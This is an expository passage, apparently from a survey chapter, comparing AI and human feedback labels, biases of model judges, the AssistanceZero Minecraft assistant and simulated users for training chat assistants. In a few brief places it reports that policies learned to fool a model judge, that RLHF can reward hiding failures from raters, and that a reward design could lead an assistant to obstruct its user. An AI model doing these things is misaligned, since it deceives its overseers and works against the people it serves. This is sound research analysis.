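The direct test is to train one policy on AI labels and another on human labels, then ask people which is better. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) did this with Google's PaLM 2 models in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. For RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a large model compared pairs of answers, and the rest of the procedure was the same as in RLHF. The model tended to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

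| People's judgement | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answer better than the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Answer harmless | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers, so neither was clearly better on those tasks. The policy trained on AI labels was clearly better on harmlessness. AI labels also cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

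This result looks better for AI labels than the 50% against 55% in AlpacaFarm. One reason may be that AlpacaFarm used the same pool of workers to label the training data and evaluate the models, so the policy trained on human labels had been trained on its evaluators' preferences. Lee, Phatale and colleagues took their human labels from existing datasets and had other people evaluate the policies. The five-point gap in AlpacaFarm is also only about twice its standard error.

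The large model agreed with the human labels on 78% of the summaries, compared with an estimated 73–77% agreement between people. That comparison overstates how well the model did, because the researchers kept only pairs on which the human labeller was confident. Across tasks, agreement was also a poor predictor of how useful the labels were. It was only about 72% for harmlessness, the task where AI labels did best. Within one task, however, a small test of two policies found that more accurate labels produced a better policy.

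Later results also depend on the task. *RLTHF* (2025) trained some models on labels from GPT-4o and others on human labels, then measured how often each beat its starting model. For summaries, the win rate was 59.2% with GPT-4o labels and 60.2% with human labels. For general dialogue, it was 49.2% with GPT-4o labels and 55.7% with human labels, so the GPT-4o labels gave no improvement.

### Where model judges differ from people

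Recent models can match experts on some specialised judgements. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59 on average, while the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57. Weaker models had lower correlations with the experts, down to 0.43.

Better models still differ from people in some of their judgments. In *DSArena* (2026), three recent models agreed with people's votes on 66–67% of pairs of data analyses. The models gave more weight than people did to statistical justification, and less to clear visual presentation and speed. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), models and medical specialists generally agreed on the best system but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 showed strong self-preference, and its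 ranking correlated with the specialists' at −0.2.

How well a judge agrees with people also depends on who those people are. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), one judge's ratings of a set of summaries had a correlation of 0.55 with experts' ratings and 0.04 with crowd-workers' ratings. A model 64 times larger did not close the gap, and a panel of three experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better. Pooling the two groups' ratings would have hidden the difference between them. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when raters disagree, comparing a judge with a pooled label often makes the judge seem to match or surpass people.

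How often a model agrees with human labels also depends on how researchers ask for the judgement. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), a large Llama model agreed with human labels about harmlessness 60% of the time when it compared two answers and 82% when it scored each answer separately.

Some biases come from the labels. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, while changing as little else as possible. Reward models and language model judges disagreed with the majority of three people on 39.4% of the resulting pairs of answers. Language model judges chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

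The researchers traced some of this to data used to train the reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, labellers had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. This imbalance is slight and may reflect other qualities of those answers. But a reward model that learns even a small bonus for jargon will score the answer with jargon higher whenever nothing else differs, and a policy can raise its score by using jargon in every answer. More training on pairs that marked the exaggerated version as worse reduced the disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

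*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that language model judges also give higher scores to models trained on data the judges generated. If developers train an assistant on one model's output and test it with the same model, they may mistake the assistant's similarity to that model for quality.

### Refreshing the judge with expert feedback

Developers can combine stand-in judges with human labellers. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a language model alone reproduced 75% of the original human labels on uncontroversial pairs, people working without language model tools reproduced 81%, and a language model guided by people reproduced 93%. *RLTHF* used human labels for only a selected 6–7% of its data, and its models did better than those trained entirely on human labels.

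These projects improve the labels before the policy trains, so the labels can become outdated as the policy changes, as they did in Pong. Gao and colleagues calculated how much fresh labels might add. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula gains the term β × d × log k. In the example above with a peak of 1.36, four rounds would add 0.5 × 2.7 × 1.39, or about 1.9. This assumes α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

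Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried such a procedure on two tasks without a checkable answer, writing short stories and planning experiments in AI alignment. The policy was a small model, and a model of similar strength served as the stand-in judge. The expert wrote a detailed critique of an answer and gave it a score. One version of the procedure worked as follows:

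1. The expert critiques a sample of the policy's answers, and the researchers put a scoring guide or examples based on these critiques into the stand-in's prompt.
2. The policy trains against the stand-in for 50 steps.
3. The expert scores about 100 new answers. If the scores have not fallen significantly, training continues.
4. If they have, the policy has begun to overoptimise. Training stops, the expert critiques fresh answers, and the researchers update the stand-in.

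The regular checks matter because Ye and Benton found overoptimisation hard to reverse. In a second version, they fine-tuned the stand-in on the critiques, which made it robust enough to update at fixed intervals without these checks.

The table shows each version's improvement as a percentage of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. The savings are relative to the number of answers the expert had to score for that direct training.

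| Stand-in judge | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated through its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

With more critiques, fine-tuning also reached 100% on the stories, but the saving fell to threefold. Updating the prompt did not help with the research plans, where the stronger stand-in had already done just as well without new feedback. The written critiques were important, because a stand-in trained only on the expert's scores led to overoptimisation within 200 steps of every update.

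The expert in these experiments was itself a language model, a stronger one from Anthropic's Claude family, so the reduction in expert critiques was measured with an expert that doesn't tire and can critique thousands of stories. Even after a twentyfold reduction, roughly 7,500 critiques remain, which would take one person about 1,900 hours at 15 minutes each. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. Their results support using a stand-in for most of the scoring and an expert to correct it, but a trial with human experts is needed to show how much of the reduction would remain.

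## A Minecraft building assistant trained against models of its user

A simulated judge only has to evaluate what the assistant has done, but a simulated person working alongside the assistant also has to act. Researchers have studied this kind of simulation in the video game Overcooked, where both players know the goal, and in a Minecraft building task, where only the person knows it.

### Overcooked partners with and without human data

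Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. They have to stay out of each other's way and divide up the work.

Game-playing programs usually learn by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. This works in competitive games because an opponent's mistake only helps the program, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a program chooses a move that earns 8 points if its partner responds perfectly, but only 1 if the partner doesn't.

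The alternative was to train the policy with a model of a person. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing 12 to 17 games in each of five kitchens and trained a network to predict a player's next action (behaviour cloning, or imitation). They used half the recordings to build a model for training the policy and the other half to build a second model for testing it. In most kitchens the policy started with self-play and switched gradually to the human model. Policies trained with a competent human model from the start tended to rely on it to do all the work.

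Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person with one type of partner. The policy trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play policies in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than both plain self-play (p = 0.01) and a small group of policies that had trained together (p < 0.01). This analysis left out 41 games that were incomplete or in which people did not try to do the task. When the games in which people did not try were included, the advantage over plain self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

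The self-play policies were rigid. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they stuck to one direction of travel and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The policy trained with the human model could lead or follow. Its advantage over self-play was smaller with people than with the imitation model used as a simulated test partner, perhaps because people learned to work around the self-play policies and the imitation model could not. It had no clear advantage in two kitchens, and the human model was poor in both.

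An imitation model also behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so training with one may help by preparing a policy for more situations, whether or not the model resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but two later experiments make it more plausible.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 self-play policies separately and kept three copies of each, from the start, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new policy with all 96 copies as partners. The early copies represented beginners, and the separate training runs produced different habits. In games with 114 people, the new policy delivered significantly more soups than one trained with a human model. People also preferred it as a partner, though this result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). The policy trained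 with the human model again beat self-play.

Without the early and middle copies, deliveries with a simulated human partner fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. However, Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues. A better human model might have narrowed the gap.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchens instead of the partners, as Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They trained one policy by having it play with itself in a vast number of automatically generated kitchens. Eighty people then played with it in one of two kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher than a policy trained in those same kitchens by Strouse and colleagues' method. A different self-play method, which makes the practice partner act partly at random, scored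 higher still. But people rated Jha and colleagues' policy as the better partner, and it collided with them less often.

Methods like these can work without human data because all the players have the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a partner who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. A policy trained by Strouse and colleagues' method ignored this preference and put onions in the tomato soup, making it worthless, because it had trained with partners who differed in skill but not in goals.

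### A game in which only the person knows the goal

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for people whose goals it does not know. They treat the task as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward:

R(state, person's action, assistant's action; θ)

The reward parameters, θ, describe the goal. The program draws θ at random at the start, and only the person sees it. The assistant sees the state and both players' past actions. Both try to maximize the total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. Once developers have chosen a model of the person, they can train the assistant to be the best possible partner for that model.

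In the Minecraft version, θ is a house. The players build in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which is empty or holds one of nine types of block. The distance to the goal is the smallest number of blocks that the players still have to place or break, and

reward = distance before the actions − distance after them

A correct action earns a point and a harmful one loses a point. The houses come from a collection that people built in an earlier study. More than 10^400 goals are possible, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work on assistance games. The players cannot send messages, so the assistant has to work out the design by watching the person build.

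Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove an incentive to deceive in RLHF. An assistant trained on people's judgements can gain by hiding a failure from them, as in the example of the discarded error messages. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ, so the assistant gets no reward for making a person wrongly believe that a wall is finished. It also has an incentive to find out what the person wants, because it can't score well otherwise.

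This argument requires a training program that can compute the true reward, which is possible in Minecraft because the designers supply the house to be built. But the experiment did not test the argument, since the blocks are in plain view and the assistant has little opportunity to mislead anyone.

An assistance game doesn't need people to judge finished behaviour, as RLHF does, but it does need a human model, a simulated operator that produces a plausible next action in any situation the assistant creates. If the model's actions indicate its goal in a different way from people's actions, the assistant will misread people's goals.

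### Eight models of a builder

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models of three kinds. Two were reward-based models, which learned by reinforcement learning to build a given house as efficiently as possible. One used a standard algorithm called PPO, and the other used AlphaZero, which had mastered Go and chess.

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions. The people worked alone in half of the sessions and with an experienced player as assistant in the other half. Three models learned to imitate people, one from the solo sessions, one from the assisted sessions and one from both.

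The last three combined imitation with planning, using a method called piKL. Each looked ahead for actions that would bring the house closer to completion, starting from those the imitation model predicted were likely. They therefore avoided many of the imitation model's mistakes while still building roughly as a person would.

The table compares the models with people. The prediction loss is the average of −log P(the person's actual action) for people building alone, so lower is better. The other columns give the share of a house that each model completed alone.

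| Human model | Prediction loss | After 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based, PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-based, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo sessions | 2.11 | 13% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 18% | 71% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Planning plus imitation, solo sessions | 2.18 | 40% | 82% |
| Planning plus imitation, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 42% | 92% |
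| Planning plus imitation, all sessions | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| People | | 42% | 95% |

A loss of 1.89 corresponds to giving the person's actual action a probability of about 15%, which is good when the game has over 20,000 possible actions. PPO's loss corresponds to a probability of about 5 in a million. The reward-based models build more than twice as fast as people and in a different order. The imitation models predict single actions best but build too slowly, because their small errors add up.

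Planning corrects this but makes the model's predictions slightly less accurate. The model's speed closely matches human speed partly because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the single setting that determines how far it departs from imitation. With a lower value, the model completed 60% of a house in five minutes, and with a higher one, it completed 36%.

The models have other limits. They represent five people, one of whom had never played Minecraft. The planning step assumes that the assistant will do nothing, so the model doesn't plan to leave the roof to an assistant that has shown it can build roofs. The model chosen for the later experiments, which combines planning with imitation based on all sessions, predicted people less well when they had an assistant, with a loss of 2.20 compared with 1.98 without one.

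### Predicting the house before choosing an action

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried to train the assistant with PPO, using the imitation model based on all sessions as its partner. The table shows averages over 1,000 sessions with houses not used to train the assistant. The human model's actions are the blocks it placed or broke.

| Assistant | House completed | Human model's actions | Built by the assistant |
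|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the best adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO learned to build almost nothing. Suppose a position should either hold stone or stay empty, and the probability of stone is p. Placing stone there earns

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

points on average, which is a gain only if p is above 0.5. Early in training the policy has no good estimate of p, and most of its placements lose points, so it stops placing blocks. To do better, it would have to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a noisy score that also depends on the other player.

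One of the adjustments rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may benefit from stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

AssistanceZero separates the two problems. It extends AlphaZero, which plans by trying out sequences of actions in simulation. AlphaZero has to know what each action will earn and what state will follow, but here the reward depends on the unseen house and the next state depends on the person. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network to predict both, and plans as follows:

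1. From everything that has happened so far, the network estimates the probability of each block type at every position in the finished house. It also estimates the probability of each action the person might take next.
2. The search picks an action for the assistant, draws an action for the person from these estimates, and works out the state that results.
3. It calculates the expected reward by averaging over possible houses: Σ P(house) × R(state, actions; house).
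4. It repeats this from the new state until it reaches one that it has not yet examined, and adds the network's estimate of the reward still to come.
5. After 100 such simulations, it favours the actions it has tried most often, which are generally those with the best results.

During training, the program has access to the real house and the human model's next action, so it can correct each prediction directly. The network learns about every position in the grid, including those where the assistant never placed a block. It also learns to choose the actions that the search favoured. The trained network did just as well without searching, so the search was useful mainly for training. A version without memory of earlier steps built nothing useful.

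### Testing each assistant with every human model

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. This is a cross-simulator evaluation like those in the telephone experiments. The table shows how many blocks the human model had to place or break in some of these pairings. The imitation and planning models in the table are the versions based on all 18 sessions.

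| Assistant trained with | Tested with imitation | Tested with planning plus imitation | Tested with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 250 | 389 |
| PPO | 191 | 230 | 401 |
| AlphaZero | 192 | 215 | 434 |
| Imitation | 166 | 204 | 529 |
| Planning plus imitation | 159 | 183 | 450 |

The assistants trained with the planning-plus-imitation model were the most helpful overall. The one in the table saved its training partner 67 actions, about 27% of the work, and the pair still completed 91% of the house. It also helped the imitation model about as much as the assistant trained with that model did. Each result averages only 100 sessions, so a difference of seven actions means little. The assistants trained with reward-based models helped both of these partners much less.

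No assistant saved the PPO model any work, not even the one that had trained with it. The PPO model finishes almost the whole house within five minutes, which leaves an assistant little time to infer the design and help. Developers can reasonably ignore this result, since no person builds that fast. But an average over all eight models would have given it the same weight as the others, so the choice of test partners matters as much as their number.

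### The study with people

Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people test AssistanceZero, the assistant trained with planning plus imitation. Each person had to build a house that neither they nor the assistants had seen before. The game showed it as a transparent blueprint that only the participant could see. After a practice round, they built the house four more times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an experienced human player, and with a supervised baseline. They did not know which assistant they had.

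The baseline's training copied two stages used to train language models. A network first learned to predict a builder's actions from 10,000 simulated sessions, without seeing the blueprint. It then learned to imitate the human assistant in the recorded sessions. In simulation, the baseline saved the human model only about four actions.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the baseline and 4.0 for the human expert. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points either side of each average, so AssistanceZero was clearly better than the baseline. People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone, although by the lenient standard of a one-sided test (p < 0.05).

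Participants were most impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In two sessions, it did things nobody had programmed it to do. In one, it had built the walls one block too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. In the other, after the person marked out a foundation, the assistant dug out the inside.

This is good evidence that an assistant trained with a human model based on 18 recorded sessions can be useful to other people. The study does not show whether the human data was necessary, because no participant played with an assistant trained with a reward-based model or with a varied group of simulated builders like the cooks in Strouse and colleagues' experiment.

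### The missing comparison with RLHF

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but their baseline included no training on people's judgements. They give three reasons for leaving it out. RLHF normally treats the assistant as the only player. It also usually compares single responses, and a rater would struggle to say whether the assistant should have moved left or up. Finally, imitation alone often brings language models close to the results of full RLHF.

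The second reason is not decisive. Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare clips of robots and games in which single movements were just as hard to judge. Raters could have compared clips of an assistant at work in the same way. An assistant trained by reinforcement learning on the raters' choices would still have needed another player to practise with, but the human model could have been that player.

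The baseline also had much less practice in helping. It learned to help from nine recorded sessions, while AssistanceZero trained for about 8 million steps, enough for more than 5,000 full-length sessions. The comparison therefore shows that practising with a simulated person works better than imitating a few examples of human help, but not that an assistance game works better than learning from human feedback.

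Participants also had fixed preferences, because they were copying an assigned blueprint. People who design a house as they build might change their plans halfway through, or come to like the assistant's roof and keep it. The reward would count that roof as a mistake if it differed from the blueprint. The study cannot show how the assistant would deal with such people.

Inferring even a fixed goal remains difficult for language models. *MindZero* (2026) tests a helper in a small grid world, where a player in the human's role wants to put together two blocks of particular colours. The helper has to come up with possible goals itself and revise them at every step. It saves the player little time if it waits too long to commit to a goal, but committing too early to the wrong one means it has to undo its work. *MindZero* measures the helper's performance by how much sooner the player finishes.

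Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending AssistanceZero to chat assistants by treating messages as actions and a written task description as θ. One language model would play the person, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. M R and colleagues' training on hidden details of photographs, described at the start, is close to this design.

For programming, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code has to pass. If the user cannot see some of the tests, the assistant is rewarded for fixing bugs that the user would never have noticed, and the argument about deception holds for whatever the tests cover. The argument is weaker when a language model is the judge. Fooling the simulated user would no longer earn reward, but fooling the judge would, and the policies that Liu and colleagues trained learned to fool the judge.

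## Chat assistants trained against role-played and data-fitted users

The Minecraft study left open whether a training partner has to resemble a person. In May 2026, Suh and colleagues tested this for chat assistants. They trained copies of one model with four different simulated users, kept everything else the same, and had people compare the results.

### Four simulated users

All four simulators started from the same 14-billion-parameter language model. Three are role-played users, meaning the model is prompted to act as a person with a certain intent, put little effort into its messages and make occasional mistakes. The fourth is a data-fitted user, which Suh and colleagues trained on 268,636 WildChat conversations.

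| Simulated user | First message | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Role-played | Prompted model | Prompted model |
| Role-played, real openings | A real one from WildChat | Prompted model |
| Role-played, personas | A real one from WildChat | Prompted model with a randomly chosen manner |
| Data-fitted | A real one from WildChat | Model trained on WildChat |

The personas include an impatient user who answers questions with "just guess", a careless typist, and someone who asks things the assistant cannot know, such as what a colleague would think.

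The assistant was a model with 3 billion parameters. Two other language models read each finished conversation, together with the user's intent, and scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average of the two scores was the reward. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

### Which assistant people preferred

In the study with people, 283 participants each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. The three assistants tested were the untrained one, one trained with the simplest role-played user, and one trained with the data-fitted user. Two of them replied side by side at every turn. The participant chose the better reply and continued the conversation from it, for at least five turns.

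| Comparison | Choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-played against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Data-fitted against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Data-fitted against role-played | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-played user therefore made no difference that people could detect. Participants often described the resulting assistant's replies as complete and polished but stiff and full of bullet points. They found replies from the assistant trained with the data-fitted user more personal and attentive to context, though sometimes too long.

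The comparison between the two trained assistants doesn't separate the effect of the type of simulated user from the effect of the opening messages. The simplest role-played user wrote its own opening messages, while the data-fitted user began with real ones. The other two role-played users also began with real messages, but people did not try the assistants trained with them.

Neither assistant controlled a whole conversation, since each turn built on whichever reply the participant had chosen. The study measured which replies people liked but could not show whether one assistant would have led to a better document or saved time.

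### Real openings, personas and simulator size

WildBench, an automatic test, separates the effects of the four simulators. It uses 1,024 WildChat conversations that Suh and colleagues kept out of training. The assistant writes only the last reply in each conversation, and three language models that had no part in the training check that reply against a list of about 11 requirements. The assistant whose reply meets more requirements wins the comparison.

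| Assistant trained with | Wins against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 51.1% |
| Role-played user | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-played user, real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-played user, personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Data-fitted user | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Real openings alone raised the win rate by 4.5 points. Personas added little. The assistant trained with them won 51.0% of its comparisons with the one trained with real openings alone, which is within the margin of error. The assistant trained with the data-fitted user still beat the one trained with the role-played user with personas in 58.5% of comparisons. Since both users started with real openings, this advantage must come from the later messages. The ranking was the same with an even smaller assistant of 1.5 billion parameters.

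WildBench favours the data-fitted user because both draw on the same collection of conversations. This may be one reason the assistant trained against that user beat the untrained one more often on WildBench than in the study with people.

The advantage also depended on the task. The assistant trained with the data-fitted user met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing, and 10.2 more in editing, than the one trained with the simplest role-played user. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics or programming. Training with the data-fitted user seems to have improved how the assistant responds to a person, but not its ability to solve problems.

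Simulating the user with a larger model produced better assistants when the user was data-fitted, but not clearly when it was role-played. Assistants trained with data-fitted users of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter user won 56.8% of its comparisons with the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter user. For the role-played user with personas, Suh and colleagues switched to a newer, more capable model family. Assistants trained with its 14- and 32-billion-parameter models as users met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements, neither clearly better than the original 57.7%. A stronger general model writes more fluently, but this doesn't make its messages more like those of real users.

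### Why a predictable user is a poor partner

Suh and colleagues then ran a cross-simulator evaluation, the method that dialogue researchers had introduced for telephone systems. They added a fifth simulated user for testing only, trained on more recent WildChat conversations, mostly with newer versions of ChatGPT. The table shows the judges' average scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Each column is an assistant, and each row is a simulated user.

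| Tested with | Untrained | Role-played | Real openings | Personas | Data-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Data-fitted | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Newer data-fitted | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the data-fitted user had the highest score in every row, even with role-played users it was not trained with. With the simplest role-played user, all four trained assistants scored within about a point of each other, so a developer who tested only with that simulator would have had no reason to prefer one. With the newer data-fitted user, their scores spanned almost ten points. Here, personas added about two points with both data-fitted users.

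Suh and colleagues' proposed explanation is that role-played users react too predictably. They cooperate, write in complete sentences and follow up in a sensible order, so training covers only a few of the ways a conversation can go. Real users are less orderly. One person in WildChat wanted to turn a website into a PDF, received a list of steps, and replied only "Can you do that for me?" An assistant that rarely sees such replies in training does not learn to handle them.

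The effect grows during a conversation, because the assistant's next reply has to build on every earlier awkward message and weak reply. Suh and colleagues compared two assistants turn by turn, one trained with the data-fitted user and one trained with the role-played user given real openings. The gap between them stayed about the same when both talked to the role-played user with real openings. When both talked to the data-fitted user, scores fell at later turns, and they fell much faster for the assistant trained with the role-played user. This growing gap fits the theoretical limits on simulator error, which rise with conversation length. In the study with people, the assistant trained with the data-fitted user also tended to win more often at later turns, but the margins of error were wide.

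The table shows which assistant is best more reliably than it shows how much each improved. In conversations with the data-fitted user, the assistant trained with the simplest role-played user scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, yet people saw no difference between them. The scores come from the same judges the assistants were trained to please, so part of the apparent improvement may be specific to those judges.

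The same language-model judges supplied the reward in every condition of the experiment, and no assistant learned from people's ratings or from a reward model fitted to them. The results therefore show the value of human data for simulating users, but not for judging the assistant. In October 2026, Naous and colleagues varied both the simulated user and the source of the reward, and one source was their simulator's own satisfaction ratings. Every trained version did better than the untrained assistant. But the simulator's ratings derive from a language model's interpretation of what users wrote, so using them as the reward does not test human judgement either.

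### Using the recorded conversations directly

Building a data-fitted user requires real conversations, which can also be used to train an assistant directly. Suh and colleagues tried this with the same judges and algorithm. For each user message in a recorded conversation, the assistant reads the conversation up to and including that message and writes one reply, which the judges score.

On WildBench, this assistant won 63.0% of its comparisons against the assistant trained with the simplest role-played user and 57.9% against the one trained with personas. It tied with the assistant trained with the data-fitted user, winning 49.3%. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the data-fitted user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than this one, depending on the test partner.

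The WildBench result overstates the benefit of training on recorded conversations, because the test and the training exercises both consist of a fixed history and one reply. The test cannot measure the benefit of a question that helps two turns later. Even so, a developer with good records should try training on them before building a simulator. Training with a role-played user did worse on WildBench than training on records, and training with a data-fitted user had only a small advantage over records in conversation. People did not try the assistant trained on records, so its value to them is unknown.

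### A role-played user that did help

An earlier study, *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), reported clear gains with people after training with a role-played user. Its researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to take an active part in writing, programming and mathematics. Suh and colleagues adapted their role-playing prompt from this study and used the same three kinds of writing task with people, so the different outcomes need an explanation.

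CollabLLM scores a reply by its effect on the conversation. After a candidate reply, the program simulates up to two further turns, does this three times, and averages the scores of the resulting conversations:

score = success at the task − length penalty + interactivity

For writing, success is measured by how similar the finished text is to a target article that only the simulated user can see. The length penalty is 0.0001 per token (a word or part of a word), up to a maximum of 1. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1, mainly by whether the assistant asks relevant questions and addresses the user's needs. Asking a question doesn't raise the success score immediately, but it can do so a turn later if the user's answer improves the text.

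In the study with people, 201 Mechanical Turk workers each wrote a document with one assistant over at least eight turns. Workers who used CollabLLM reported 17.6% higher satisfaction than those who used the original model, and spent 10.4% less time. They rated 56.9% of their documents 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the original model. A third group used the original model with a prompt telling it to ask questions, but the prompt alone did not produce the same benefit. CollabLLM's users spent 15.6% less time than this group, and some of that group complained that the assistant kept asking the same things.

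The choice of reward may explain much of the difference between the studies. In simulated writing tasks, the best-rated version of CollabLLM doubled the interactivity score from 0.46 to 0.92, while similarity to the target rose only from 0.322 to 0.368 and the assistant's output fell from 2,490 to 2,000 tokens. With these averages, the reward formula gives an increase from about 0.53 to 1.09, four fifths of it from interactivity. Suh and colleagues rewarded only helpfulness, on a scale they took from Wu and colleagues. Helpfulness had been one of the weaker alternative rewards in the original study, although the judge there rated single replies rather than whole conversations. An assistant rewarded for asking questions can learn to ask them even if the simulated user is not very realistic.

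The simulated users also differed in how much they knew. CollabLLM's user had the whole target article, so the assistant could learn real requirements by asking. The users in the later experiment had only a summary of the intent, such as wanting to convert a website to PDF, and had to make up any further details, so asking for them probably did little to improve the judges' scores. M R and colleagues' photograph assistant, which also proved useful to people, was trained with a partner that had complete information too. Role-played users seem to work when the assistant has to learn one skill and the user's prompt contains the answers the assistant should seek.

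Other differences make the comparison less certain. Wu and colleagues generated CollabLLM's initial training conversations with GPT-4o as the assistant, so the smaller model may have improved partly by learning from a stronger one. They also trained CollabLLM on writing in particular, while Suh and colleagues trained on every kind of request in WildChat. The human evaluations differed too. Someone who works with one assistant for half an hour can experience the benefit of an early question, but someone choosing between two replies may prefer a draft to a question. Neither study tested CollabLLM's reward with both kinds of simulated user, which would help separate these explanations.

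### Building a user from conversation records

The recipe for the data-fitted user comes from Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, which introduced a model called UserLM. UserLM's training has three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a WildChat conversation and summarises what the user wanted, leaving out the details.
2. A program turns the conversation into exercises. Each one gives the summary and the conversation so far, and the correct answer is the user's next message. After the assistant's last reply, the correct answer is a special marker that ends the conversation.
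3. The model trains on about a million such exercises from 343,951 conversations.

Researchers need a summary to direct the simulator to a particular task, but it has to be vague, because a simulator given a full summary just repeats it.

Naous and colleagues used perplexity to measure how well UserLM predicts users' words. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. On conversations from a different collection, the 8-billion-parameter version had a perplexity of 7.4, while a prompted Llama assistant of the same size had 36.3. Training worked better when it started from a model that had only learned to predict text than from one already trained as an assistant. Suh and colleagues started from an assistant model, so their experiment may understate what a data-fitted user can do.

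Assistants prompted to play users also slip out of that role. In one test, the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant claimed not to know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o tried to answer its own question in 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM. GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation where the real user had.

A simulated user can make tasks harder because it is realistic or because it is flawed. As the assistant in mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also simulated the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. However, UserLM's messages conveyed only 77% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for the GPT-4o user, and often added requirements, which may have caused some of the failures. The tasks were not run with human users, so it is unclear which score is closer to the one GPT-4o would get with them.

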